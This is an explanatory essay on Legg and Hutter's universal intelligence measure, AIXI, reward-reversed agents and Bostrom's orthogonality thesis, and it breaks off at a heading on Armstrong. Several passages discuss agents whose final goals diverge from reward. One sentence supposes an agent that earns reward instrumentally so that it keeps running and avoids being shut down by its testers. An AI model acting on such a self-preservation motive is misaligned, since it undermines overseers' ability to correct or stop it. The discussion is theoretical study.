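# Universal intelligence and the separation of capability from goals

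## What are the intelligence measure and the thesis it is said to support?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how well an agent achieves goals across a very large range of situations. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* because the usual intelligence tests suit people and work badly on anything else. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it is little help in testing a fly, a chess program or a robot. Legg and Hutter wanted one absolute scale for all of these.

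The orthogonality thesis comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant machine could devote itself to curing diseases or to counting grains of sand. Writers on machine intelligence have used the universal intelligence measure, and the ideal agent that scores highest on it, to argue for this thesis and to argue that machines far more intelligent than humans are possible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use the measure in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter. It gives some formal grounding to their discussion of human-level and superhuman machines, though they do not apply it literally.

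### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter began with psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Robert Sternberg defined it as skill in achieving whatever a person wants, and remarked that some people want good grades while others want to play basketball well. Many such definitions tie intelligence to an individual's success in partly unknown surroundings. Legg and Hutter examined more than 70 definitions, by the count in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and condensed the common features into one sentence that doesn't specify which goals: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

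An agent here is anything that chooses actions. The environment is whatever receives those actions and returns observations and a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and a player guesses before they settle whether none, one or two will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise, and the game repeats. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the amount won is the reward. The history is the full record of guesses, coin results and winnings up to a given moment.

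Suppose a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many heads two coins will show. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess "one", which wins an average of 50 cents a round, while always guessing "two" wins 25. But the player does not know that the coins are fair. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in about 81 rounds out of 100, and a player who keeps count will eventually switch to guessing "two". Legg and Hutter therefore define an agent, π, as a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, μ, is a rule that takes the history and gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Neither definition restricts how the agent or environment works internally.

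A goal built into an agent would limit it to that one goal. Reward lets a tester set new goals without explaining them in words, which is impossible with a dog or most machines. A trainer can hand out treats, and the dog will work out which trick earns them. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that, in a narrow sense, every agent in their framework has the same fixed goal, to collect as much reward as possible. This is easily confused with the broader sense, in which the goal varies because each environment has its own conditions for reward, such as winning at chess, solving a puzzle or guessing correctly about coins.

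An agent's score in a single environment is its expected total reward, V(μ,π), which is the sum of its rewards over the whole interaction, averaged over all chance outcomes. This definition has to be modified because rewards that continue forever can add up to infinity, and infinite totals can't be used to rank agents. The ranking can also depend on when the agents are compared. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round with another that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the explorer has 36 and the other agent about 90, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to about 900.

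A common remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. But at 5 per cent a round, an agent plans only about 20 rounds ahead, and whatever fixed rate is chosen, some task requires planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so any preference for early or late rewards comes from how the environment schedules them. An endless coin-guessing game with a dollar at stake each round would break this rule. A game that offers half a dollar, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, satisfies it. If the coins are fair, a player who always guesses "one" in that game has an expected total of 0.5.

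### The formula

A single environment tests only one skill. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, would have been helpless after a small change in the rules of chess. Legg and Hutter therefore average over the largest set of environments they consider reasonable, which is every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, subject to the cap on reward. These environments can involve chance. For example, a very short program can calculate that a fair coin has probability one half of landing heads, even though no program can predict the tosses.

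There are infinitely many of these environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that people count the preference for simplicity as part of intelligence. Giving simple environments more weight favours, on average, agents with that preference. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

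Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, but a trillion digits recorded from coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than they are. For an environment, K is in effect the length of the shortest description of its rules. No program can calculate K in general, so the intelligence measure is a definition, and practical tests have to use approximations.

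The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so its bits are counted on a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another universal machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine simulate the old one. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but concede that it can change agents' relative scores.

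The full definition is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

Υ (capital upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The sum Σ runs over all admitted environments μ, and V(μ,π) is the agent's expected total reward in each. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of description. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore has 1/1,024 of the weight.

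The weight depends on an environment's complexity, which can differ greatly from its difficulty. An intricate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but trivially easy. Legg and Hutter check the formula against simple agents, and the ranking is roughly what one would hope for. A random agent scores low. A basic learner, which keeps a table of the actions that earned reward after each observation, does better in almost every environment. It also outranks Deep Blue, because chess is a single environment with a small weight. They leave the human score open, since much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

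### Why AIXI has the highest score

The ideal agent AIXI came before the measure, Υ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) traces AIXI to work that Hutter published in 2000. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from a ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment it might be in, with simpler environments more probable. After each observation, it revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. It then works through the possible futures and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. In the coin game, it would consider fair coins, biased coins and much stranger arrangements, and update their probabilities after each toss. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it tries an unfamiliar action when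 the information is likely to bring more reward later, and stops once it is certain enough about its surroundings.

AIXI's place at the top of the scale follows from a short piece of algebra. Imagine that a lottery picks the environment before play begins, and that each environment's chance in the draw is its weight, 2^(−K(μ)). The weights add up to at most 1, and any remainder is a chance of drawing nothing and earning nothing. Call this lottery ξ, the weighted mixture of all environments. An agent's expected reward in the mixture is simply the weighted sum of its expected rewards in the separate environments. If environment A has probability one half and B one quarter, and an agent expects 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, then before the draw it expects 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give the general case in one line, which in the notation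 used here reads:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π) = V(ξ,π)

Leike and Hutter use a slightly wider class of environments and discount later rewards, but neither choice affects the argument. They define AIXI as a policy that is optimal in the mixture ξ, meaning that it maximizes V(ξ,π). Since V(ξ,π) and Υ(π) are the same quantity, AIXI has the highest score by definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states as a formal proposition that a policy is optimal in the mixture exactly when it has maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence.

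AIXI gets the top score because the definitions of AIXI and Υ share a set of weights, and this result holds only when both use the same reference machine. The score is therefore not independent evidence that Υ captures intelligence or that AIXI is intelligent in some further sense.

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this weighting, but Genewein and colleagues note that other agents can earn more in particular environments. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". By the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering "yes" every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and live. "Yes" was still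 the intelligent answer, given what the player knew, and an agent's Υ score rises with choices that bring more reward on average. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it, but it serves as an upper limit.

### Rewards, utilities and final goals

Reward is a number the agent receives at each step. A utility function assigns a value to whole histories, or to states of the world, and so expresses what an agent is after. The two can differ even in the coin game. A player might care only about saying "two" as often as possible, regardless of the dollars won. A utility function that counts the "two"s in the history describes this player exactly.

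Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their framework simplifies the source of reward. They point out that rewards for particular agents are not built into the universe, and that what counts as reward is an interpretation of its state. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the environment, but they fold this system into the environment for convenience.

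*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI by giving the agent a utility function over histories to maximise, so environments need only produce observations, not rewards. The utility function must be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the value of a history. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent values pressing a button once, and values it more the later it does so, but gets nothing if it never presses. At every moment it does better to wait one more step, but if it always waits, it gets nothing.

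Philosophers also distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone wants to do for its own sake, but most people do because not filing would interfere with things they care about. Many different final goals can lead to the same instrumental ones. An agent that wants to count sand and an agent that wants to make paperclips both have reason to stay in existence, at least until they finish. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals.

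### The thesis, and Hume

Bostrom states the thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." If intelligence and final goals were the perpendicular axes of a graph, nearly every point would represent an agent that could in principle exist. He grants some exceptions, such as a very simple system, which might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay clever for long. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom says plainly that it does not mean giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

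Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Some philosophers require more of a rational agent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan superbly around this preference, and that is enough for great intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

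Bostrom relates the thesis to the view of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Someone who believes an umbrella will keep off the rain won't fetch one unless they also want to stay dry. Hume's view, if right, defeats the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would arrive at certain beliefs, for example about what is good, and that those beliefs would by themselves give it new motives.

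However, Bostrom notes that the thesis does not depend on Hume's view of motivation. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or it might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be possible to build a powerful optimising system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Refuting Hume's view about what moves an agent to act therefore does not by itself refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about which agents are possible.

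Legg and Hutter, like Bostrom, treat intelligence as skill at getting results and leave the results unspecified. But Υ is a definition, while the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what can exist. One can define a fast runner without mentioning a destination, but the definition does not prove that there could be a fast runner heading to every destination. Υ also averages over many goals, and such an average does not automatically disregard the agent's own goal. This leaves open what a definition of intelligence can show about which goals intelligent agents may have.

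## In what sense does the measure ignore goals?

People who call universal intelligence independent of goals may mean different things. One is that Υ averages over goals, so no single goal decides the score. Another is that an agent's own goal has no effect on its score, so a sand-counter and a reward seeker would rank equally if they planned equally well. A third is that any goal can go with any score. A school exam shows that the first claim can hold when the second doesn't. The exam may average over a dozen subjects, but a brilliant pupil who wants to fail it will fail, and nobody can tell from the marking scheme whether such pupils exist.

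Υ averages over goals but weights them very unequally. An agent's own goal affects its score, as a game with two buttons proves. Whether every combination of goal and score is possible depends on which agents are possible, and an average alone cannot determine that.

### Goals inside environments

The formula for Υ has no separate term for the goal because Legg and Hutter define goals through each environment's reward rules. To set a new task, a tester only has to specify a new environment. In the coin game, for example, the tester could keep the same coins and the same three guesses but reward the player for guessing wrong. This would count as a different environment with its own term in the sum. Rewarding only a correct guess of "two" would create yet another, so a sum over all environments is also a sum over goals.

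Other formal accounts separate goals from environments. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the utility function lies outside both the agent and its environment. It defines the problem that the agent's designer must solve, and the agent need not represent the function at all. An environment and a utility function together make a "task environment". Each μ in the Legg–Hutter sum is a task environment in this sense, and splitting it into an environment and a utility function shows how much weight a goal gets.

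Let d stand for the dynamics, the part of the environment that produces observations, and let u stand for the reward rule, which turns histories into rewards. One way to write a program for the whole environment is to take the shortest program for d, add the shortest program for u, and join them with a fixed piece of code c bits long. The shortest program for the environment can't be longer than this one, so

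K(μ) ≤ K(d) + K(u) + c

Adding a goal to given dynamics therefore takes up to about K(u) extra bits. It can take far fewer, because the reward rule can reuse parts of the dynamics. A program that simulates chess and ends the game at checkmate already tests for checkmate, so a rule that rewards checkmate needs few extra bits.

A row of 100 switches illustrates the effect on the weights. Suppose one environment rewards the agent for turning them all on, while another rewards it for setting an irregular pattern, such as 100 coin tosses would produce. Specifying "all on" takes only a few bits, while specifying the irregular pattern takes about 100. If the difference is a full 100 bits, the environment with the irregular goal has 2^(−100) times the weight of the other, which is less than one part in 10^30. An agent could fail at that goal completely with almost no change in its score.

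With 100 switches, however, there are 2^100 patterns. Nearly all of them are irregular, and their tiny weights add up to a total comparable with the weight of "all on". This matters for an agent that can learn which pattern the environment rewards. If the reward rises with the number of switches in the right position, such an agent can reach any pattern by flipping one switch at a time and keeping each change that raises the reward. An agent that always turns everything on typically gets about half the switches right. So Υ does give weight to a general ability to learn complicated goals, even though it gives almost no weight to any particular one.

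Legg and Hutter warn that experimenters must be careful when interpreting the results of a rat trained with rewards, because those results mix its skill at solving the task with its skill at discovering what the task is. Υ mixes the same two skills. An agent may lose reward because it plans badly or because it is slow to find out what earns reward, and its score does not distinguish between these causes.

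### Why equal weights do not work

Trying to make a measure neutral between goals by giving them all equal weight can make it useless. This is the main problem with equal weights, and it can arise even with a finite collection of environments. With infinitely many environments, equal weights are impossible, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes.

Suppose a player chooses between buttons A and B, twice. Before play begins, the tester writes down a reward of 0 or 1 for every situation that could arise. There are two possible choices in the first round and four possible pairs of choices by the second, so the table has six entries and the tester could fill it in 64 ways. Suppose the tester tosses a fair coin for each entry, so all 64 tables are equally likely. A single game uses only two entries, one for each round. Whatever the player's policy, 16 tables give no reward, 16 give a reward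 only in the first round, 16 only in the second, and 16 in both, so every policy averages a reward of 1/2 per round.

Learning does not help this player, because the first reward carries no information about the next one. If pressing A gives a reward of 1 in the first round, 32 of the 64 tables remain possible. Pressing A again gives a reward in 16 of them, and pressing B also gives a reward in 16.

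Mathematicians call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems, after one that Wolpert and Macready published in 1997 about optimisation algorithms. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved one for a modified Legg–Hutter measure that uses finite-state machines as environments. Each machine has a fixed number of internal states, and after each action it moves to a new state and outputs an observation and a reward. Hibbard gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, and required that no machine ever return to a state it has left. Under these conditions every agent gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards.

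The proof pairs machines. For any machine and any action in one of its states, the collection contains a partner machine that is identical except that it gives a different reward for that action in that state. The agent can reach the state only once, so it cannot tell the two machines apart beforehand and behaves identically in both until it gets there. Every possible reward is therefore equally common at every step. If machines could return to earlier states, an agent could repeat an action that had earned a high reward before, and the argument would fail. Hibbard admits that the condition may seem artificial, but argues that the physical universe satisfies it, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from returning to an earlier state. He later published the result in a journal, as *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011).

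Hibbard's partner machines differ only in their rewards, so his proof applies directly to goals. If the dynamics are fixed, states still never repeat, and the measure averages evenly over every way of attaching rewards to states and actions, the same pairing shows that all agents get the same score. AIXI would score the same as a random agent. A measure of this type can rank agents only if it gives some goals more weight than others.

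Some critics, including Edmonds, have argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which Υ does not have. They accept that a more general theorem might limit how well computable agents can score, though they know of none. Such a limit would not apply to AIXI, which is incomputable. Lattimore and Hutter defend a similar position on machine learning in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). Others often cite no-free-lunch theorems to argue that a successful algorithm needs subject-specific knowledge, but Lattimore and Hutter argue that one universal bias is enough for success in all interesting subjects. They support this with a classification algorithm that, under reasonable assumptions, performs well on every problem with enough structure to have a short description.

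These replies justify unequal weights, but they don't show that the weights should halve with every extra bit. Hibbard points out that Occam's razor is a rule for choosing answers, whereas the programs in Υ serve as questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so perhaps they deserve more weight. But he also notes that shorter programs occur more often in random sequences of bits, and that one may want to weight environments by how likely they are to occur. Either way, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero for their infinite sum to be finite. A finite number of environments therefore determines all but an arbitrarily small part of any agent's score, so in practice Υ averages over a finite list of goals.

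One alternative is to limit the environments in advance. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes an approach that includes every environment up to a given size or complexity and limits the number of steps. It treats the choice of distribution as crucial to any such definition. Hibbard proposes both a lower and an upper limit on the length of environment programs. Since the collection is then finite, the weights can increase with complexity. He would also write the programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, so that similar actions tend to have similar results, as they do in the physical world. This makes the measure somewhat less general, but the environments more closely resemble the situations in which people use their intelligence.

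### Stating the weights on goals

Υ sets its weights on goals indirectly, through the length of environment programs. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposes to state them separately. His measure, pragmatic general intelligence, has one probability distribution over environments, ν, and another over goals, γ. An agent's score is its expected performance on goals drawn from γ in environments drawn from ν. In simplified form, which leaves out the time each goal allows and treats the two draws as independent, this is

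Π(π) = Σ ν(d) γ(g) V(d,g,π)

Here d is an environment without a built-in goal, g is a goal, and V(d,g,π) is how well the agent π achieves g in d. Suppose there is one environment and two goals, winning at chess and proving theorems. Agent X scores 0.9 at chess and 0.3 at theorems, while agent Y scores 0.7 at both. If the goals have equal weight, Y leads by 0.7 to 0.6. If chess has a weight of 0.8 and theorems 0.2, X leads by 0.78 to 0.7, even though neither agent has changed.

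Goertzel wants a measure closer to the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for particular goals and environments. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe argue that any real intelligence with limited resources will have structures that correspond to the tasks and environments in which it arose. Goertzel also offers a second version of the measure that accounts for the computation the agent uses to achieve each goal. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he calls pragmatic general intelligence a slight generalisation of the Legg–Hutter definition. The generalisation separates goals from environments and allows weights other than 2^(−K).

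*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) takes a similar approach, tying every claim about general intelligence to a stated distribution of tasks. When the agent has to work autonomously, the paper adds a distribution over goals and a rule that turns each goal into a task. Someone who calls a system generally capable then has to say which goals they mean and how often each comes up. Readers can dispute those choices more easily than choices implicit in the design of a reference machine.

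The distribution γ describes the goals on which the tester assesses the agent, as the reward rules do in Υ. Neither depends on what the agent itself wants. An agent that cares only about chess may do badly at theorems for lack of interest, and its score will fall just as if it lacked ability.

### How an agent's own goal changes its score

Legg and Hutter write that a random agent has the lowest intelligence, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". By making this exception, they concede that what an agent is trying to do can affect its score, and a small game shows by how much.

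Suppose again that there are two buttons, A and B, but now one always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The player does not know which is which, and each case has weight 1/2. The game lasts two rounds. A reward seeker tries A first, stays with it if it gives 1, and otherwise switches to B. It gets a total of 2 if A is the rewarding button and 1 if B is, because it then gets nothing in the first round. Its average total is 1.5, or 0.75 a round. No policy can do better, because the first choice is a guess.

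A second agent wants only to press A. It presses A twice, earning a total reward of 2 in one case and 0 in the other, an average of 0.5 per round. A third agent wants as little reward as possible. It also tries A first, but switches only if A gives a reward.

| Agent | Total if A pays | Total if B pays | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Agent that only wants to press A | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
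| Random agent (expected) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reward minimiser | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

These rewards can add up to 2, which is more than the Legg–Hutter definition allows, but halving each reward fixes this. The last column shows an agent's expected total for the whole game after halving.

The reward minimiser learns as much from the first round as the reward seeker does, and uses the knowledge equally well for its own purpose. No agent could get less reward on average, yet it ranks below an agent that chooses at random. The agent that wants to press A achieves its goal perfectly, but ranks level with the random agent. A brick resting on the button would get the same score as a superb planner that had considered and rejected every alternative, because they behave identically in this game.

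An agent's full Υ score covers many other environments, and the agent that likes pressing A might do better in some of them. But whether it earns reward there again depends on what it wants. Similarly, a child who finds an intelligence test boring and ticks boxes at random will get a low mark, however well they could have done with more interest.

Legg and Hutter consider whether an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having anything it wants to achieve, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. That reason does not apply to the agent that presses A, which has an objective and acts on it. The score leaves out its success because that success earned no reward.

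*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) makes a related objection to the whole framework, which is that environments do not, strictly speaking, give rewards. Some states of the environment are more favourable than others relative to the agent's goals, so the definition has to presume an agent with a clear goal that assigns values to states. If so, it might seem fairer to score each agent by how well it achieves its own goal, which would give the agent that presses A the maximum score.

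But so would the brick, if the tester credits it with the same goal. An agent could also raise its score by wanting something easier. A person who wants to prove a famous conjecture and fails would rank below one who wants to sit in a chair and succeeds. Scoring by the agent's own goal also requires the tester to know that goal, and inferring it from conduct is a separate problem. Legg and Hutter avoid these difficulties by giving every agent the same tasks, so agents that want something else lose points.

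### Reward-reversed twins

The gap between the reward seeker and the reward minimiser is an instance of a general theorem. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extend the Legg–Hutter framework to allow negative rewards, or punishments, with every reward between −1 and 1. They then define a "dual" for each agent. This is a twin that behaves as the original would behave if it mistook every reward for a punishment of the same size, and every punishment for a reward. In symbols, if π is the agent and π′ its twin, then

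π′(a|s) = π(a|s′)

where s is the history, s′ is the same history with the sign of every reward reversed, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a after s. Each environment μ has a reversed version μ′ in the same way. It behaves like the original but gives a punishment wherever the original gives a reward, and the other way round.

The two-button game illustrates the definition if one button gives 1 and the other gives −1. The reward seeker's twin is the reward minimiser. It tries A, then switches if it receives 1, which it treats as a punishment, and stays if it receives −1, which it treats as a reward. Reversing the environment where A gives 1 produces the environment where B gives 1. With these rewards, the reward seeker averages 0.5 a round, the minimiser averages −0.5, and the agent that only presses A averages 0.

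Alexander and Hutter first prove that a twin in the reversed environment earns exactly the opposite of what the original agent earns in the original environment:

V(μ′,π′) = −V(μ,π)

An agent and its twin therefore go through the same sequence of actions and observations, with the same probabilities, and differ only in the signs of their rewards. The theorem about intelligence follows by adding up all the environments. Suppose each environment has the same weight as its reversed version. Then every contribution to the score of π has an equal and opposite contribution to the score of π′, and

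Υ(π′) = −Υ(π)

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, and that −r is a possible reward whenever r is. The sum includes only computable environments in which every agent has a well-defined expected total reward between −1 and 1. This excludes an environment that gives rewards of 1 and −1 alternately for ever, since the running total never converges. Most importantly, the reference machine must be symmetric, meaning that an environment and its reversed version have the same Kolmogorov complexity.

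An ordinary reference machine need not satisfy this last condition, but Alexander and Hutter show how to turn any such machine into one that does. Every program on the new machine begins with the keyword POS or NEG. The machine runs the rest of the program as usual after POS, and with the sign of every reward reversed after NEG. Each environment and its reversed version then have programs of equal length. The construction requires histories to be encoded as bits so that the code for one history is never the ending of the code for another. Otherwise, the machine could not determine where in its input the history begins and so could not reverse the rewards.

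The result can fail if the reference machine is not symmetric. Such a machine might have a very short program for an environment that gives every agent a total reward of 1. If that environment has enough weight, every agent gets a positive score, including those that try to avoid reward. The original Legg–Hutter measure cannot give negative scores either, because it has no negative rewards. Alexander and Hutter's theorem therefore applies to a measure extended to include negative rewards, with a symmetric reference machine. Even without these conditions, a skilled reward minimiser can rank below a random agent, as the two-button game shows.

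Alexander and Hutter give an informal argument for wanting a symmetric machine, based on averages. They suggest it would be odd for an agent and its twin to have the same score unless that score was zero. Suppose a third agent tosses a coin before each environment and behaves as the original agent on heads and as the twin on tails. Its score should be halfway between theirs. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its own twin but should make no difference to its intelligence, so its score should be zero. The original agent and its twin must then have opposite scores. Alexander and Hutter consider this natural and reasonable for a measure of average performance, but they do not call it an absolute law.

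An agent that ignores reward behaves identically when the signs of the rewards are reversed, so it is its own twin. The theorem then implies that its score equals its own negative, and so must be zero. The agent that always presses A therefore scores exactly 0 on any symmetric machine. So does Deep Blue, if it chooses its moves from the position on the board alone. For every environment that rewards winning at chess, another with equal weight rewards losing, and Deep Blue's skill loses it as much reward in the second as it gains in the first.

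Some differences between goals don't affect the score. Alexander and Hutter leave as an exercise the proof that, on a suitable machine, relabelling the actions doesn't change the score. An agent that wants only to press B then gets the same score as one that wants only to press A. But the measure can still give both agents a much lower score than a reward seeker of equal skill.

### Does taking the absolute value help?

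Alexander and Hutter consider repairing the measure by using the absolute value of Υ, so that an agent that scores −0.5 would count as just as intelligent as one that scores 0.5. They compare the agent with the negative score to a person who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test. Getting every answer wrong is as hard as getting every answer right, so one might assume that the person did it on purpose. They also quote Socrates, who observed that an ignorant person who tries to lie will often tell the truth by accident, while a wise person can lie consistently.

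They say the absolute value of Υ would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis more closely than Υ itself, but they do not choose between the two. In their view, Υ measures performance, and its absolute value measures an agent's ability to push reward consistently in one direction, up or down.

Taking the absolute value gives the reward seeker and the minimiser equal scores, but the agent that presses A still scores zero, so this removes the effect of only one difference in goals. It also fails for an agent whose goal depends on the environment. Suppose an agent seeks reward when the first thing it observes is a red light and avoids reward when it is a blue one. If the weights of the two groups of environments happen to balance, the gains and losses cancel out and the agent scores zero, even though it might be equally skilful in every case.

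An owner who knew that an agent's score was negative could reverse the rewards and make the agent as useful as its twin. But finding the sign may be impossible. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which one environment and its reversed version dominate the score. The environment gives a reward of 0.01 and then waits for the agent to submit a computer program. Submitting one brings a reward of −0.51, followed by a reward of 1 if the program ever stops. An agent that submits a program therefore ends with a total of 0.5 if the program stops and −0.5 if it doesn't, and no method can decide which will happen for all programs. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether the sign is computable on some other symmetric machine.

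### Reward as a means

One could reply that a capable agent with other goals will often earn reward anyway, because reward is useful for pursuing them. People who don't care about money for its own sake still work for it. An agent's final goal might then make little difference to its score, provided the agent was clever enough to see how reward would help it.

The reply works in some environments. Suppose the two-button game lasts ten rounds, and button A locks for good after the second round unless the player has earned at least 1 by then. The player knows this rule but not which button pays. An agent that wants to press A as often as possible, and just keeps pressing it, will get only two presses if B pays. An agent with the same goal that plans ahead will try A, see that it pays nothing, press B once to earn the 1, and then press A for the other eight rounds, for a total of nine presses.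 In the first two rounds, the planning agent behaves exactly like the reward seeker and earns the same average of 0.75 a round.

After the second round the planner has no further use for reward. If B gives reward, the reward seeker keeps pressing B and finishes with 9, while the planner finishes with 1. If A gives reward, both finish with 10. Averaged over the two cases, the reward seeker gets 0.95 a round and the planner 0.55, only a little above the 0.5 of an agent that always presses A. An agent that wants reward as a means collects as much as its goal requires, which can be much less than the maximum.

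The reply fails completely in the original two-round game, because reward can't be used to get anything else there. The agent that wants to press A has no reason to press B, however intelligent it is. The reply also fails when earning reward interferes with the agent's goal, as it always does for the reward minimiser, or when reward would be useful but the agent cannot discover this in time.

Alexander and Hutter's symmetry also bears on this reply. On a symmetric machine, every environment in which reward unlocks button A has a counterpart of equal weight in which punishment unlocks it. An agent could plan perfectly to press A, start with the same weights on environments as Υ, and ignore the sign of rewards when choosing between equally good actions. Because its goal doesn't involve reward, the best action after any history is also the best after the same history with all the signs reversed.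 The agent is therefore its own twin, and its score is exactly zero. It collects whichever of reward or punishment helps it press A, and the two cancel out over all environments.

The reply therefore works only for an agent that already has some reason to expect reward to be more useful than punishment. People have plenty of reason to expect this of money. So does an agent that needs to keep running and knows its testers will shut down low scorers. But these reasons hold only in some environments, and an average over all computable environments also includes those where they don't. In the original measure, which has no punishments, the cancellation need not be exact, but the definition still doesn't guarantee that reward will serve an agent's other goals.

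An agent that presses A and does nothing else can never average 0.75 in the two-round game. This would show that some goals cannot go with high intelligence only if intelligence meant nothing more than a high Υ score. Bostrom means skill in choosing means to ends, and by that standard an agent that wants to press A, and presses it, has made no mistake. Its low score is therefore no evidence against his thesis. To defend the thesis, one would have to show that a highly skilled agent could exist for more or less any goal, perhaps by describing how to construct it. The fact that Υ averages over many goals is no evidence of this.

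## How is the measure used to argue that any goal can go with high intelligence?

Arguments that construct an intelligent agent for any given goal usually start from AIXI. Stuart Armstrong gave the fullest argument of this kind. Bostrom had already argued, without using AIXI, that any goal can go with high intelligence.

### Bostrom's two axes

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental reasoning. An agent that is good at finding plans can use this ability for any goal, as a driver who knows the quickest routes can use them to reach a hospital or to get away from a robbery. Bostrom therefore pictures intelligence and goals as separate axes of a graph.

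Bostrom expects people to resist this picture because they imagine every mind as a variation on their own. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed an insect-like monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a different evolutionary history would find her attractive. Bostrom thinks people make similar mistakes about machines. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. He suggests that it would be easier to build a machine that wants to count grains of sand than one with human values.

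Some points on the graph may be empty because a simple system lacks the memory for a complicated goal. An agent may also need to connect a goal to its decisions before it has that goal, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. For example, a phone can store the text of a constitution without having the goal of upholding it.

John Danaher, in the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), observes that Bostrom never argues directly that intelligence and final goals are independent. In Danaher's reconstruction, the first premise is that orthogonal properties can vary independently, and the second is that intelligence and final goals are orthogonal. It follows that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. But the first premise only explains what "orthogonal" means, so the argument depends on the second, which Bostrom supports only by answering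 objections to it. Danaher also wonders whether, if some goals need more intelligence than a simple agent has, there might be others that a highly intelligent agent could not keep.

### Armstrong's narrower thesis

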